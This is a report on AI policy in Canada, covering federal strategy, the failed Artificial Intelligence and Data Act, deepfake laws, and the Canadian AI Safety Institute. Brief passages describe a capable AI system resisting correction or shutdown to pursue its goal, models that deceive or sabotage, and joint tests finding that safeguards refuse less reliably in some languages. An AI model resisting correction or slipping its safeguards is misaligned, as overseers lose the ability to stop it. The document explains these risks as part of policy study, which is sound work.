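# AI governance and safety advocacy in Canada

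## How Canada makes AI policy, and the terms of the debate

Canada has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). A binding directive applies to federal departments when they automate decisions. Companies are subject to privacy, criminal and election law, and several provinces have passed their own statutes. A voluntary code covers generative AI, which produces text, images or software code. A federal minister for AI, several advisory bodies and a few advocacy groups debate what should come next. None of the world's largest AI developers is Canadian, so much of what Ottawa would like to influence happens in other countries.

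### The 2017 strategy

Canadian AI policy began as science policy. The federal budget of March 2017 proposed $125 million (all sums are in Canadian dollars) for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, according to the Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The government chose the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds researchers across many universities, to run it. CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* describes it as the world's first national AI strategy.

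Most of the work went to three institutes: the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal, and the Vector Institute in Toronto, which opened that same month. In return for the money, they were to hire scientists, do more research and train more students (Smith, 2017). Kooperation International, a German portal on research policy, lists four goals for the strategy. Three were about researchers, graduates and centres of excellence. The fourth, which came closest to governance, was "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI.

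The funding built on Canada's existing strength in AI research. Amii's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2017) pointed out that the University of Alberta had worked on AI for decades. Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal had helped to create deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on which today's AI systems are based. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, and Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 (Casovan, Piovesan and Pascu, *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*).

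Large companies did not follow, partly because of how the strategy was designed. Ottawa paid for professorships and graduate training and hoped that foreign firms would invest in Canada. But researchers can move, and anyone can use their published results. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013 and employed him for the next decade. Cohere, a Toronto developer of language models, is the best-known exception, but it is far smaller than its American rivals.

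The second phase of the strategy was meant to correct this. The *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, lists new funding of $443.8 million in the 2021 budget and $174 million in late 2024, with commercialization and technical standards added to research. The 2021 sum included $208 million over ten years for CIFAR's programmes, up to $20 million for each institute to help businesses use AI, and $40 million for computing capacity, which is little compared with what the leading American developers spend. Standards, the only pillar that resembles rule-making, got $8.6 million, or about 2 per cent of the 2021 total.

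### Who decides

Prime Minister Mark Carney sets the direction of AI policy. Evan Solomon is Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation and is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026). Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) does most of the policy work, including on AI for All, the national strategy of June 2026. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the public service, sets the rules for the government's own use of AI.

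ISED lists four AI advisory bodies, one of which has finished its work. The Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) names the leaders of two of them. AM800 CKLW's *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI advisory council* (2026), a Canadian Press story, mentions two more, one on culture and one on labour.

| Body | Began | Subject of its advice |
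|---|---|---|
| Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence | 2019 | Research leadership, economic growth and Canadian values; Diane Gutiw and Olivier Blais, both from technology firms, became co-chairs in 2025 |
| Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | March 2025 | Risks from AI systems, and research priorities for the Canadian AI Safety Institute; Bengio became its chair |
| AI Strategy Task Force | September 2025 | The 2026 strategy; now finished |
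| Council on AI and culture | March 2026 | Protection and growth of the cultural industries |
| Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence | October 2026 | The whole of the AI for All strategy, including safety |
| Council on AI and labour | First met October 2026 | Skills, worker rights and job transitions; mostly unions |

The prime minister's council is the closest to power. A small team in the Privy Council Office, the prime minister's own department, supports it, while ministers stay accountable for decisions, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The release promises "independent" advice, but Carney's office told the Canadian Press that he would play an active part in setting the agenda, so the council has less freedom in choosing its topics than in deciding what to advise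 on them. Two of its 13 members, Bengio and the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, are known for work on AI safety. Most of the others come from investment, banking, consulting, technology companies or public service, to judge by the biographies in BetaKit's *Federal government launches new national AI council*.

Parliament is the other route into policy. House of Commons and Senate committees can study a subject whether or not a bill is before them. They call witnesses and publish recommendations, which do not bind the government. For a group without money or a seat on a council, an invitation to testify may be the most direct access it can get.

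### How a bill becomes law, and how it dies

The House of Commons and the Senate must pass a federal bill with identical wording. First reading only introduces the bill. At second reading, members debate its principle and scope and vote on whether to send it to committee. The committee may hear witnesses, goes through the text clause by clause, proposes amendments and reports back, as Gowling WLG's *Bill C-36* (2026) explains. If the bill passes a vote at third reading, it goes to the other chamber for the same stages. If the Senate changes a bill from the House, the House has to consider the changes. A bill on police access to communications was heading toward this step in November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate committee amends Liberal lawful access bill C-22 to strengthen privacy safeguards*. Royal Assent then makes the bill law, although the duties it creates may take effect years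 later.

Prorogation can stop this process at any point. It ends a session of Parliament without an election, and the Governor General orders it on the prime minister's advice. A government bill that has not received Royal Assent by then dies on the Order Paper, the list of pending business. To revive it, ministers must reintroduce it and either start from the beginning or persuade the House to resume at the stage it had reached.

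Bill C-27 died in Parliament in January 2025, two and a half years after it was introduced, according to Mondaq's *Ottawa Tables Long-awaited Federal Privacy Reform Legislation*. The bill's third part was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the only general AI law that a Canadian government has put before Parliament.

### What binds in late 2026

The most detailed federal rule on AI applies to the government itself. The Treasury Board launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and covers systems that make or support decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated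 Decision-Making*, this includes a tool that screens résumés for a federal job or one that summarises a client's file for the officer who decides on a benefit, but not a spam filter.

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the responsible official must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before such a system goes into use. This questionnaire places the system on one of four levels, which determines the other requirements. The levels range from I, for brief and reversible effects, to IV, for permanent ones. The version of the directive before the latest amendments allowed systems at levels I and II to make decisions on their own, but required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. Systems at level II and above needed review by a qualified expert, and those at level IV also needed the Treasury Board's approval.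 Amendments in June 2025 added to the duties on transparency, testing and senior officials' accountability.

The directive has gaps. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the Canadian Armed Forces or national security systems, though the guide urges departments to follow it for security systems where they can. The department that wants a system fills in the assessment itself. The directive places no duty on companies that build AI for the public or sell it to them.

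Companies answer mainly to privacy law. The federal statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), governs how businesses collect, use and disclose personal information. Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced in June 2026, would replace its privacy provisions, require firms to disclose certain automated decisions about individuals, and allow fines of up to $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue for the most serious breaches. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36 And The Workplace* (2026) reported that the bill was still at second reading on November 16, so PIPEDA continues to apply. The bill contains no successor to AIDA. Banks and insurers face a closer deadline from their own regulators. Friesen's *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (2026) reported that in July 2026 they had less than a year to prepare to show how their AI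 makes decisions.

Parliament has moved faster on deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, and two bills on them became law in June 2026. Bill C-16 widened the Criminal Code's definition of an "intimate image" to include a fabricated sexual picture of an identifiable person, if viewers would probably mistake it for a real recording (Smith-Miodownik, 2026, *New laws enshrine latest sexual violence protections into criminal code*). Most of the bill's changes took effect on July 18 (Department of Justice Canada, 2026, *Canada restores mandatory minimums to keep kids safe from predators*). Bill C-25 bans realistic imitations of candidates, party leaders and election officials made or spread to mislead, with a defence for parody and satire. The older election law applied only to people who passed themselves or someone else off as a candidate, so it didn't cover a doctored video of a party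 leader (Riehl, 2026, *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*).

The provinces add their own rules, which vary, and Quebec's go furthest in regulating private companies. Its privacy law requires a business to tell people when it makes a decision about them solely by automated means, and to explain the decision if they ask. Penalties of up to $25 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover have applied since September 2023, according to Mondaq's *M&A Lawyers Take Note*.

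Ontario passed a law on AI in its public sector in 2024 but left the specific duties to later regulations, and none on AI existed by February 2026, according to Lerners LLP's *AI Governance Reimagined* (2026). By then, the province's privacy commissioner and human rights commission had published six non-binding principles that they will use to judge public bodies. Regulations under the same act on cyber security and on digital technology that affects minors took effect in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Ontario Introduces Cyber And Educational Technology Regulations*. Manitoba followed Ontario's pattern in 2026, enacting a public-sector AI law that has no start date and leaves much of its content to regulations, according to Mondaq's *Manitoba’s Public Sector Artificial Intelligence And Cybersecurity Governance Act*. In November 2026, Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content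 that would require people to disclose their use of AI in some circumstances, according to Kervin's *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content* (2026).

### The voluntary code

Canada has only a voluntary code of conduct to govern generative AI specifically. The government launched it in September 2023 as a stopgap, with measures for firms to adopt "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA, in the words of the OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2025). AIDA never became law, and the code remains in place.

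Signatories to the code commit to six outcomes: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and validity and robustness. The code has no penalties for breaking these commitments. A firm's specific duties depend on whether it develops a system or manages its operation, and on whether the public can use the system. All developers promise adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Developers of public systems have the most duties, and also promise outside audits before release, a free way to detect content their system made, and a published description of their training data.

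The official list from ISED (2023) and the government's March 2025 announcement both give 46 signatories, while AI Governance Tracker, an independent site, gives 51. Cohere and IBM signed, along with all three national institutes, the bank CIBC, Mastercard and a real estate regulator in Quebec. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic are not on the list. The promises about audits and adversarial testing would matter most for the systems those five companies build, but none of the five has made them in Canada.

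### Three concerns under one word

People in this debate use "safety" for at least three different worries, and a measure that answers one may do nothing for the others.

Present harms come from AI that organisations already use routinely. A screening tool may treat some applicants unfairly, a benefits system may give no reasons for its decisions, or a firm may mishandle personal data. Privacy and human rights commissioners stress these harms, and unions add the effect on jobs. The directive on automated decisions and the privacy statutes address present harms.

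Misuse means deliberately using AI to do harm, through sexual deepfakes, fraud, election disinformation or cyberattacks. Justice and public safety ministers, child protection groups and security officials speak about it most. Early in 2026 the prime minister's national security adviser and the deputy minister of foreign affairs warned a parliamentary committee that deepfakes would probably affect the next election. The new criminal and electoral offences target misuse.

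Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The concern is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and their possible successors. Developers train these systems rather than program them, and cannot fully predict what they will do. A capable system that pursues a goal may also have reason to resist correction, because it could not achieve the goal if it were switched off. The danger would be greatest with superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly all domains. Sceptics say this concern is speculative and draws attention away from people AI is harming now. Those who take it seriously reply that safeguards must be in place before such a system exists, because it may be too late to add them afterwards.

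Bengio, who now leads research on safer designs for AI, is the best-known voice in Canada on loss of control. AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a nonpartisan not-for-profit, presses officials on the same concern. In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it cited nuclear power and aviation as models and asked the Treasury Board for continuous monitoring of advanced systems and for mandatory safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Parts of the government have also begun to look ahead. The Privy Council Office co-hosted a workshop on national security and next-generation AI, and the February 2026 report worked through five scenarios to 2030.

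The camps overlap. Bengio has also co-signed a call for laws against deepfakes, and a stolen or poorly secured frontier model would be a misuse problem and perhaps a control problem too. The law covers the camps' concerns less evenly. No federal or provincial rule in force in late 2026 requires the developer of a frontier model to test whether people could still correct or stop it.

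## The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which did not pass

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced Bill C-27 on June 16, 2022. Its first two parts would have rewritten federal privacy law and created a tribunal to go with it. The third part, AIDA, would have made private companies assess and reduce the risks of the AI systems they built, sold or ran. The House sent the bill to its industry committee on April 24, 2023, according to the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), and the committee never sent it back.

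### How the Act would have worked

AIDA would have covered AI systems in trade between provinces or countries, which includes most commercial software. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows both the original wording and the government's later changes. Both versions excluded federal institutions and anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service and the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency.

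The Act covered harm and biased output. "Harm" meant that an individual suffered physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss. "Biased output" meant a decision, recommendation or prediction that disadvantaged someone, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

Most duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, and the 2022 text left cabinet to define that term by regulation. In March 2023 the government said in the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* that it would consider how severe the possible harm was, how many people a system affected, whether they could realistically opt out, and whether another law already dealt with the risk. Its examples included tools that screen people for jobs or credit, systems that identify people from biometric data, online recommendation systems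 and self-driving vehicles.

Under the 2022 text, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would first have had to assess whether the tool was high-impact and record its reasons. If it was, the company would have had to find and reduce the risks of harm and bias, for instance by checking whether training on past hiring data had led the tool to rank men higher. It would then have had to monitor whether its safeguards worked, and publish a plain-language description of the tool's purpose, output and safeguards.

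Because it ran the tool, the retailer would also have had to publish its own description of how it used the rankings, watch for problems, and tell the minister as soon as feasible if the tool caused or was likely to cause material harm. According to the companion document, regulations would match each firm's duties to its influence over the risk. A retailer that met its own duties would not have been liable for the software company's failures.

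Individuals, such as a rejected applicant, had no role in enforcing AIDA. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, noted that only the state could hold companies to account under the Act, and she wondered whether individuals should also be able to sue. Her testimony is in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 101* (2023).

The industry minister would have enforced the Act, with help from an AI and Data Commissioner chosen from the minister's officials. The minister could have demanded records from a company, ordered an audit at the company's expense, required it to fix what the audit found, and shut down a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. The Act would have created three kinds of penalty.

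| Penalty | Conduct | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalty | Breaches that cabinet would list in regulations | An amount that regulations would set |
| Prosecution for breach of a duty | Failure to meet the Act's requirements; obstruction; false information | $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater |
| Prosecution for a criminal offence | Knowingly using illegally obtained personal data for AI; releasing a system despite a known or recklessly ignored likelihood of serious harm, which then occurs; releasing one to defraud the public, with substantial loss to someone | $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater |

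Individuals who committed the criminal offences could also have gone to prison for up to five years less a day. A company charged with breaching a duty could have defended itself by proving due diligence.

The government planned to spend at least two years after the bill received Royal Assent on consultations and regulations, and then to focus initially on education and voluntary compliance. Even if Parliament had passed the bill at the end of 2024, its main duties would not have applied before the end of 2026.

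### The amendments of late 2023

ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was introduced. On September 26, 2023, Champagne told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he would add separate duties for systems like it, along with four other sets of changes (*Evidence, Number 086*, 2023). ISED (2023) supplied the full text of the changes on November 28.

The amendments replaced the missing definition of "high-impact" with a schedule of seven classes of use, which cabinet could change by regulation:

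- decisions about employment, including hiring, pay and dismissal;
- decisions about who gets a service, at what price and in what order;
- biometric identification without consent, and biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind;
- moderation and ranking of content on search engines and social media;
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices that federal law already regulated;
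- decisions by courts and tribunals about a party before them;
- police work.

The tool that ranks job applicants would have fallen into the first class. Before the first sale, its maker would have had to test its safeguards, show that the tool worked reliably, build in features for human oversight and write an operating manual. The retailer would have had to keep people in charge of the tool and give users a way to report problems. If it suspected serious harm, it would have had to investigate and, if it confirmed the harm, report to the commissioner and stop using the tool until it had better safeguards.

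For makers of large models, the new rules on general-purpose systems mattered more. The amendments defined these as systems designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields, including ones their developers had not foreseen. Under the 2022 text, a chatbot would have come under the main duties only if it met the criteria for high-impact systems. Under the amendments, whoever first put any general-purpose system on the market would have had to do the following beforehand:

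- follow rules on the data used to develop it;
- assess the harm that any reasonably foreseeable use could cause;
- adopt safeguards against harm and bias, and test whether they worked;
- include features that let people oversee the system;
- describe its abilities, limits and risks in plain language;
- make best efforts to ensure that people could recognise its output as AI-made, if necessary with free software;
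- have a qualified third party assess whether it had met these requirements.

If a change created new risks or weakened the safeguards, the law would have treated the model as a new system, and the developer would have had to go through the list again. Whoever ran the system would have had to keep monitoring it and, after serious harm, suspend it and report to the commissioner. Breaches would have carried the same fines of up to 3 per cent of global revenue.

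These duties would have applied to foreign developers that offered their models in Canada. The law would have required companies such as OpenAI and Google, which had not signed the voluntary code, to get outside assessments. The assessor would have checked whether a company had taken the required steps, but the company would not have needed the government's permission to release a model. The amendments set no threshold of computing power or ability, so a modest general-purpose chatbot and a frontier model would have started with the same duties. Regulations could have treated them differently, but nobody had written any.

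### Objections and replies

The journalist Erica Ifill told the committee that the government had drafted AIDA without public consultation and that there was no public record of what its AI advisory council had discussed. The digital rights group OpenMedia wrote in its *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* that it was most troubled by the lack of meaningful consultation with First Nations and other Indigenous peoples.

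Champagne replied that his office and department had held more than 300 meetings with academics, businesses and civil society. One MP answered that 300 was very few in a country of 40 million, according to openparliament.ca. The mix also favoured business. Andrew Clement, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, counted 216 business and industry groups, 28 academic organisations and nine civil society groups in public records, according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. Business therefore made up about 85 per cent of the total. Champagne's letter to the committee also credited feedback received since June 2022, but the complaint was about how the government had written the bill before then.

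Others objected that Parliament could not tell what it was voting on. Elizabeth May, the Green Party leader, pointed out in the House that the bill left the criteria for high-impact systems to regulations that did not yet exist. "When will we know what the bill means?" she asked (openparliament.ca). The technology lawyer Barry Sookman said MPs and the public were uneasy that AIDA was a "shell of a bill". In *AIDA companion document overview and questions* (2023), he concluded that the companion document had not answered the main criticisms.

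Champagne said he had deliberately left the bill flexible because AI was changing quickly, and that the same approach had let PIPEDA last for two decades. The schedule of seven classes was a real concession on this point. But the committee had already begun its hearings when he announced the changes, and it waited another two months for the wording on AI. Brian Masse, the New Democratic Party's innovation critic, called the bill "significantly hollow" without the amendments, according to The Hill Times.

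Hadfield argued in *Submission on Bill C 27* that the schedule's list of sectors would make the Act too narrow, and asked the government to define high-impact systems by their degree of impact. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the amendments piecemeal and warned of unintended consequences. It had already suggested splitting AIDA from the privacy bill to allow more consultation.

People who agreed on little else objected to the choice of enforcer. Civil society groups wrote in a *Joint letter of concern* that ISED should not have sole charge of regulating AI, because its job was to support the industry's growth. A witness who preferred to rely on existing regulators, as Britain and the United States did, warned of an unaccountable bureaucracy inside ISED, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. Quaid suggested an agency similar to the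 Competition Bureau, with its own specialised staff.

The government answered that policy and enforcement had to develop together in the early years, under the minister's direction. Its amendments would have given the commissioner statutory powers to investigate and audit, and allowed the commissioner to refuse a minister's request for an audit if there were no reasonable grounds for it. But the commissioner would have stayed inside ISED, and only the minister could have ordered a company to fix or withdraw a system. Investigations would have been more independent, but the conflict of interest would have remained in the power to issue those orders, where it mattered most.

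A joint letter published by OpenMedia argued that exempting the security agencies from AIDA put some of the riskiest AI beyond independent scrutiny. ISED replied that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making already bound federal institutions, and that AIDA would still cover commercial products sold to police, courts and health authorities. This answer was reasonable for a benefits office but weak for the security agencies, since the directive exempts national security systems too.

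Industry's main worry was cost. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that compliance would raise the price of AI and so reduce its use in a country with a productivity problem. ITIF's *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee* (2024) also called the minister's sense of urgency exaggerated, "if not outright false". Adrian Schauer, who runs the home-care software company AlayaCare, was more favourable. He liked the separate duties for developers and operators but feared that developers would be held responsible for their customers' choices. Amanda Craig of Microsoft told MPs that the bill could go ahead if they adjusted the duties for high-impact and general-purpose systems, according to openparliament.ca.

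The government said that AIDA would not cover research, that it would expect less of small firms, and that uncertainty about future rules would itself drive investors away. Without the regulations, neither the government nor its critics could show what compliance would cost.

### What safety advocates asked for

AIGS Canada, a not-for-profit concerned with loss of control, wanted Parliament to broaden and pass the Act. Its founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, testified in January 2024 that many leading experts expected human-level AI in as little as two to five years, according to the group's *“Canada’s on us”*. In March, the group made its main proposal in *Feedback on the Minister’s amendments and updated recommendations* (2024), asking the committee to define high-impact systems by what they could do as well as by how people used them. Its examples of dangerous abilities were active deception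 and self-modification without instruction.

The reason was timing. The amended Act applied once a system reached the market or went into commercial use, but AIGS Canada argued that a model could escape control, or be stolen or turned into a weapon, while its developers were still working on it. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it for its own research would have had no duties under AIDA. The group also asked Parliament to:

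- remove the exemptions for government, national security, political parties and open-source software;
- let the commissioner make regulations without waiting for cabinet, under the eye of a new oversight office in Parliament;
- allow regulators to add other businesses, such as hardware suppliers, to the Act;
- make the most senior person in each company legally responsible, as Quebec's privacy law does.

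Jérémie Harris, co-founder of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, went further and proposed that Parliament forbid developing models above a certain level of computing power unless their developers could prove that the models lacked certain dangerous abilities. He did not tell the committee how developers could prove this, which would be difficult if, as he also testified, nobody could predict which abilities a larger model would have.

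These requests put safety advocates at odds with many of the Act's other critics. The letter OpenMedia published called for "a reset", while AIGS Canada urged MPs not to give up on the bill, arguing that Canadians did "not have the luxury of waiting for another bill". The committee did not vote on either group's proposals for AIDA.

### The end of the bill, and the decision not to revive it

In the spring of 2024 the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology was going through the bill line by line and had reached clause 2, which contained the new privacy act. AIDA was clause 39. At one of these meetings the committee also summoned witnesses about alleged conflicts of interest at a federal technology fund, according to its *INDU Committee Meeting*. The bill died on January 6, 2025, when prorogation ended the session.

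Carney won the election that April and appointed Solomon the country's first AI minister. In his first speech as minister, on June 10, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" and focus on the economic benefits of AI. He said the old bill was "not gone" but the government would have to re-examine it, according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation* (2025). By October he had said he would not revive AIDA, though parts of it might carry over into new legislation, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws*.

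Solomon gave several reasons. He said that the United States and China had no desire to accept constraints, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to design its own rules alone. He feared that other countries would pull ahead, and that rules which held back innovation could cause a "terrible productivity loss". He also noted that minority governments "have their own climate". The Liberals needed votes from other parties, and AIDA had few firm supporters. He chose to start with privacy and deepfakes.

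American pressure may have contributed to Solomon's decision to abandon AIDA. Carney had already dropped a tax on large technology companies to keep trade talks going, but Solomon did not publicly give trade as his reason.

The decision also suited people who had disliked AIDA for other reasons. In an article on Solomon's appointment, the law professor Michael Geist (2025) had called AIDA ill-considered and out of step with global trends. The Council of Canadian Innovators, a technology lobby group, welcomed the new approach, but Mike Murchison, who runs the Canadian AI company Ada, wanted the government to bring back Bill C-27 with added measures to widen access to AI.

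By June 2026 the industry committee was studying AI regulation again, this time without a general bill (Sookman, 2026, *AI regulation in Canada*). One witness that month warned that strict rules would drive talent and capital out of Canada without making AI any safer. The witness thought Canada could usefully adopt rules like those of American states, because AI companies already had to follow those state rules in their largest market (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology).

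## The Canadian AI Safety Institute

Champagne launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on November 12, 2024, while AIDA was stuck in committee. Hemmadi's *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (2024) reported that he had shown interest in the idea a year earlier at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) presented the institute as a complement to AIDA and the voluntary code. AIDA died eight weeks later, and the institute began its work with no law requiring AI companies to cooperate with it.

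The institute's stated goal is to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them. Its page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, lists impersonation and fraud using AI-generated text, images or recordings, as well as systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight, which covers loss of control. Champagne also made the economic argument that if people trusted AI, more of them would adopt it and productivity would rise.

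### Three organisations under one name

The institute is a programme spread across three organisations. An office at ISED coordinates policy and deals with other countries. CIFAR gives grants to researchers in Canada and abroad. The National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal research agency, carries out projects on subjects the government chooses, such as cybersecurity.

CIFAR received more than half of the launch budget. Its agreement with the department is worth $27 million and runs from November 8, 2024, to March 31, 2029, according to ISED's *Grants and Contributions*. The department expects new knowledge, cooperation between universities, companies and governments, trained researchers who stay in Canada, and research that policymakers can use. Its expected results do not include testing models. Part of the money helps the three national AI institutes hire scientists who work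 on safety. Amii built a five-person trust and safety team after the launch (Amii, 2026).

Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, lead the CIFAR programme. They work with a research council with nine other members, mostly from the national institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia, according to Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. Joel Martin directs research for the institute at the NRC, where he is also chief science officer and chief digital research officer, according to the National Research Council of Canada's *Biography*.

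Bengio has influenced the programme in several ways. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) named the international scientific report on AI safety, which he leads, as the first guide to research priorities. He also advises on those priorities as chair of the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group and leads one of the first projects the institute funded. Canada has few senior researchers in this field, so some overlap between roles was hard to avoid, but it gives one scientist's judgement a lot of weight.

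The advisory group also includes David Lie and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology and society. Duvenaud used to work at Anthropic on tests of whether its models were trying to deceive or sabotage users. He told The Logic that "no one actually has a good plan" for what happens if AI pushes society in a direction people dislike.

### The budget

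The institute's announced funding totals about $102 million. The 2024 budget provided $50 million over five years, and AI for All added another $50 million in June 2026. On December 3, 2026, Solomon announced $2 million for research on cyber defence, days after an apparent attack on a federal export control system. If the $2 million comes out of the AI for All money, the total is about $100 million.

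*Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the cyber defence money is for studying AI-enabled attacks, detecting threats earlier and improving the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The strategy's $50 million has a wider purpose. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, lists tracking new risks, technical research and "transparency evaluations of AI models". This last phrase suggests checking how open developers are about their models, but Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* describes the item as "transparent evaluations", which suggests testing models and publishing the methods.

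Safety is a small part of what Ottawa spends on AI. The 2024 budget gave $2 billion to computing capacity, 40 times what it gave the safety institute. According to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026), the federal AI strategy committed more than $200 million in June 2026 to the safety institute and the three national AI institutes combined. The safety institute's share was less than a quarter. The strategy also set aside $700 million to help smaller companies pay for computing.

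### What the research money has bought

CIFAR announced three rounds of project grants between June 2025 and March 2026.

| Announced | Grants | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Ten Catalyst projects, $100,000 each for one year | Misinformation, privacy, foreign interference and aligning AI with human values, among others |
| November 2025 | Two Solution Networks, $700,000 each over two years | Synthetic evidence in court; AI bias against speakers of some dialects |
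| March 2026 | Eight projects, more than $1 million in total | Social effects, including Indigenous data sovereignty, certifying AI for professional roles, and persuasive bias in politics |

These grants total about $3.4 million, or one-eighth of CIFAR's $27 million, with nearly a third of the agreement's term gone. The agreement also pays for staff scientists and other costs, so the grants don't account for all of CIFAR's spending, but they do show how little project research had begun by early 2026.

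Bengio's project, one of the first ten, looks for the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. A model's explanation of its answer may not match what produced the answer. For example, if a model ranks job applicants, its explanation might list a candidate's experience when the name on the résumé made the difference. A reliable method would let an inspector look for bias or deception without relying on the model's explanation. The grant was small for such a hard problem. According to Brooks in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (2025), each Catalyst project could support up to two postdoctoral researchers for a year.

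Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo and York University lead the network on courts, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. A judge who cannot recognise synthetic content may accept a fabricated recording, or reject a real one because a party claims AI made it. This network has a more practical aim: its researchers have two years to design, develop and put into use a solution, as Brooks wrote in *CIFAR launches new AI Safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (2025), so their work should run until late 2027.

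The NRC had started 13 projects by late 2025, on subjects including deepfake detection, robot safety, the risks of autonomous agents, and new tests for AI models. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025) describes the projects by subject but gives no findings.

Most of the CIFAR projects deal with present harms and misuse. Elissa Strome, who runs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, said at the launch that bias and disinformation needed urgent work, but the institute "can't ignore" existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Bengio's project, the work on human values, and the NRC's work on agents all relate to loss of control. Even so, the public list includes much less work on whether people could correct or stop a very capable system than the institute's mandate would suggest.

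### Testing models with other countries

The clearest results come from joint testing. Developers build and check their safeguards mainly in English, so a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. To find out how common this is, Singapore's institute led several countries in testing two open-weight models (which anyone can download) in ten languages. Canada's institute contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

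The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and ways around a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people also reviewed them. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the gap varied by type of harm. The automated grades sometimes differed from the human reviewers' assessments, so a fully automated test could give misleading results about a model's safety.

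This was useful work for a country with many languages, and Canada probably could not have covered all ten by itself. But open-weight models are the easiest to test because nobody has to ask the developer for access. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about whether the institute could examine an unreleased model from one of the largest companies.

The institute also gave advice on reporting such tests in its first blog post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on July 8, 2026. The post recommends as much openness as is safe, and asks evaluators to state why and how they ran a test, which model version they used, how uncertain the results are, and what relationship they have with the developer.

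To show why uncertainty matters, the post gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of plausible scores on similar questions, is 74 to 89 per cent. For a second model that answers 87 correctly, the interval calculated the same way is about 79 to 92 per cent. The ranges overlap so much that the higher score is not a good reason to prefer the second model.

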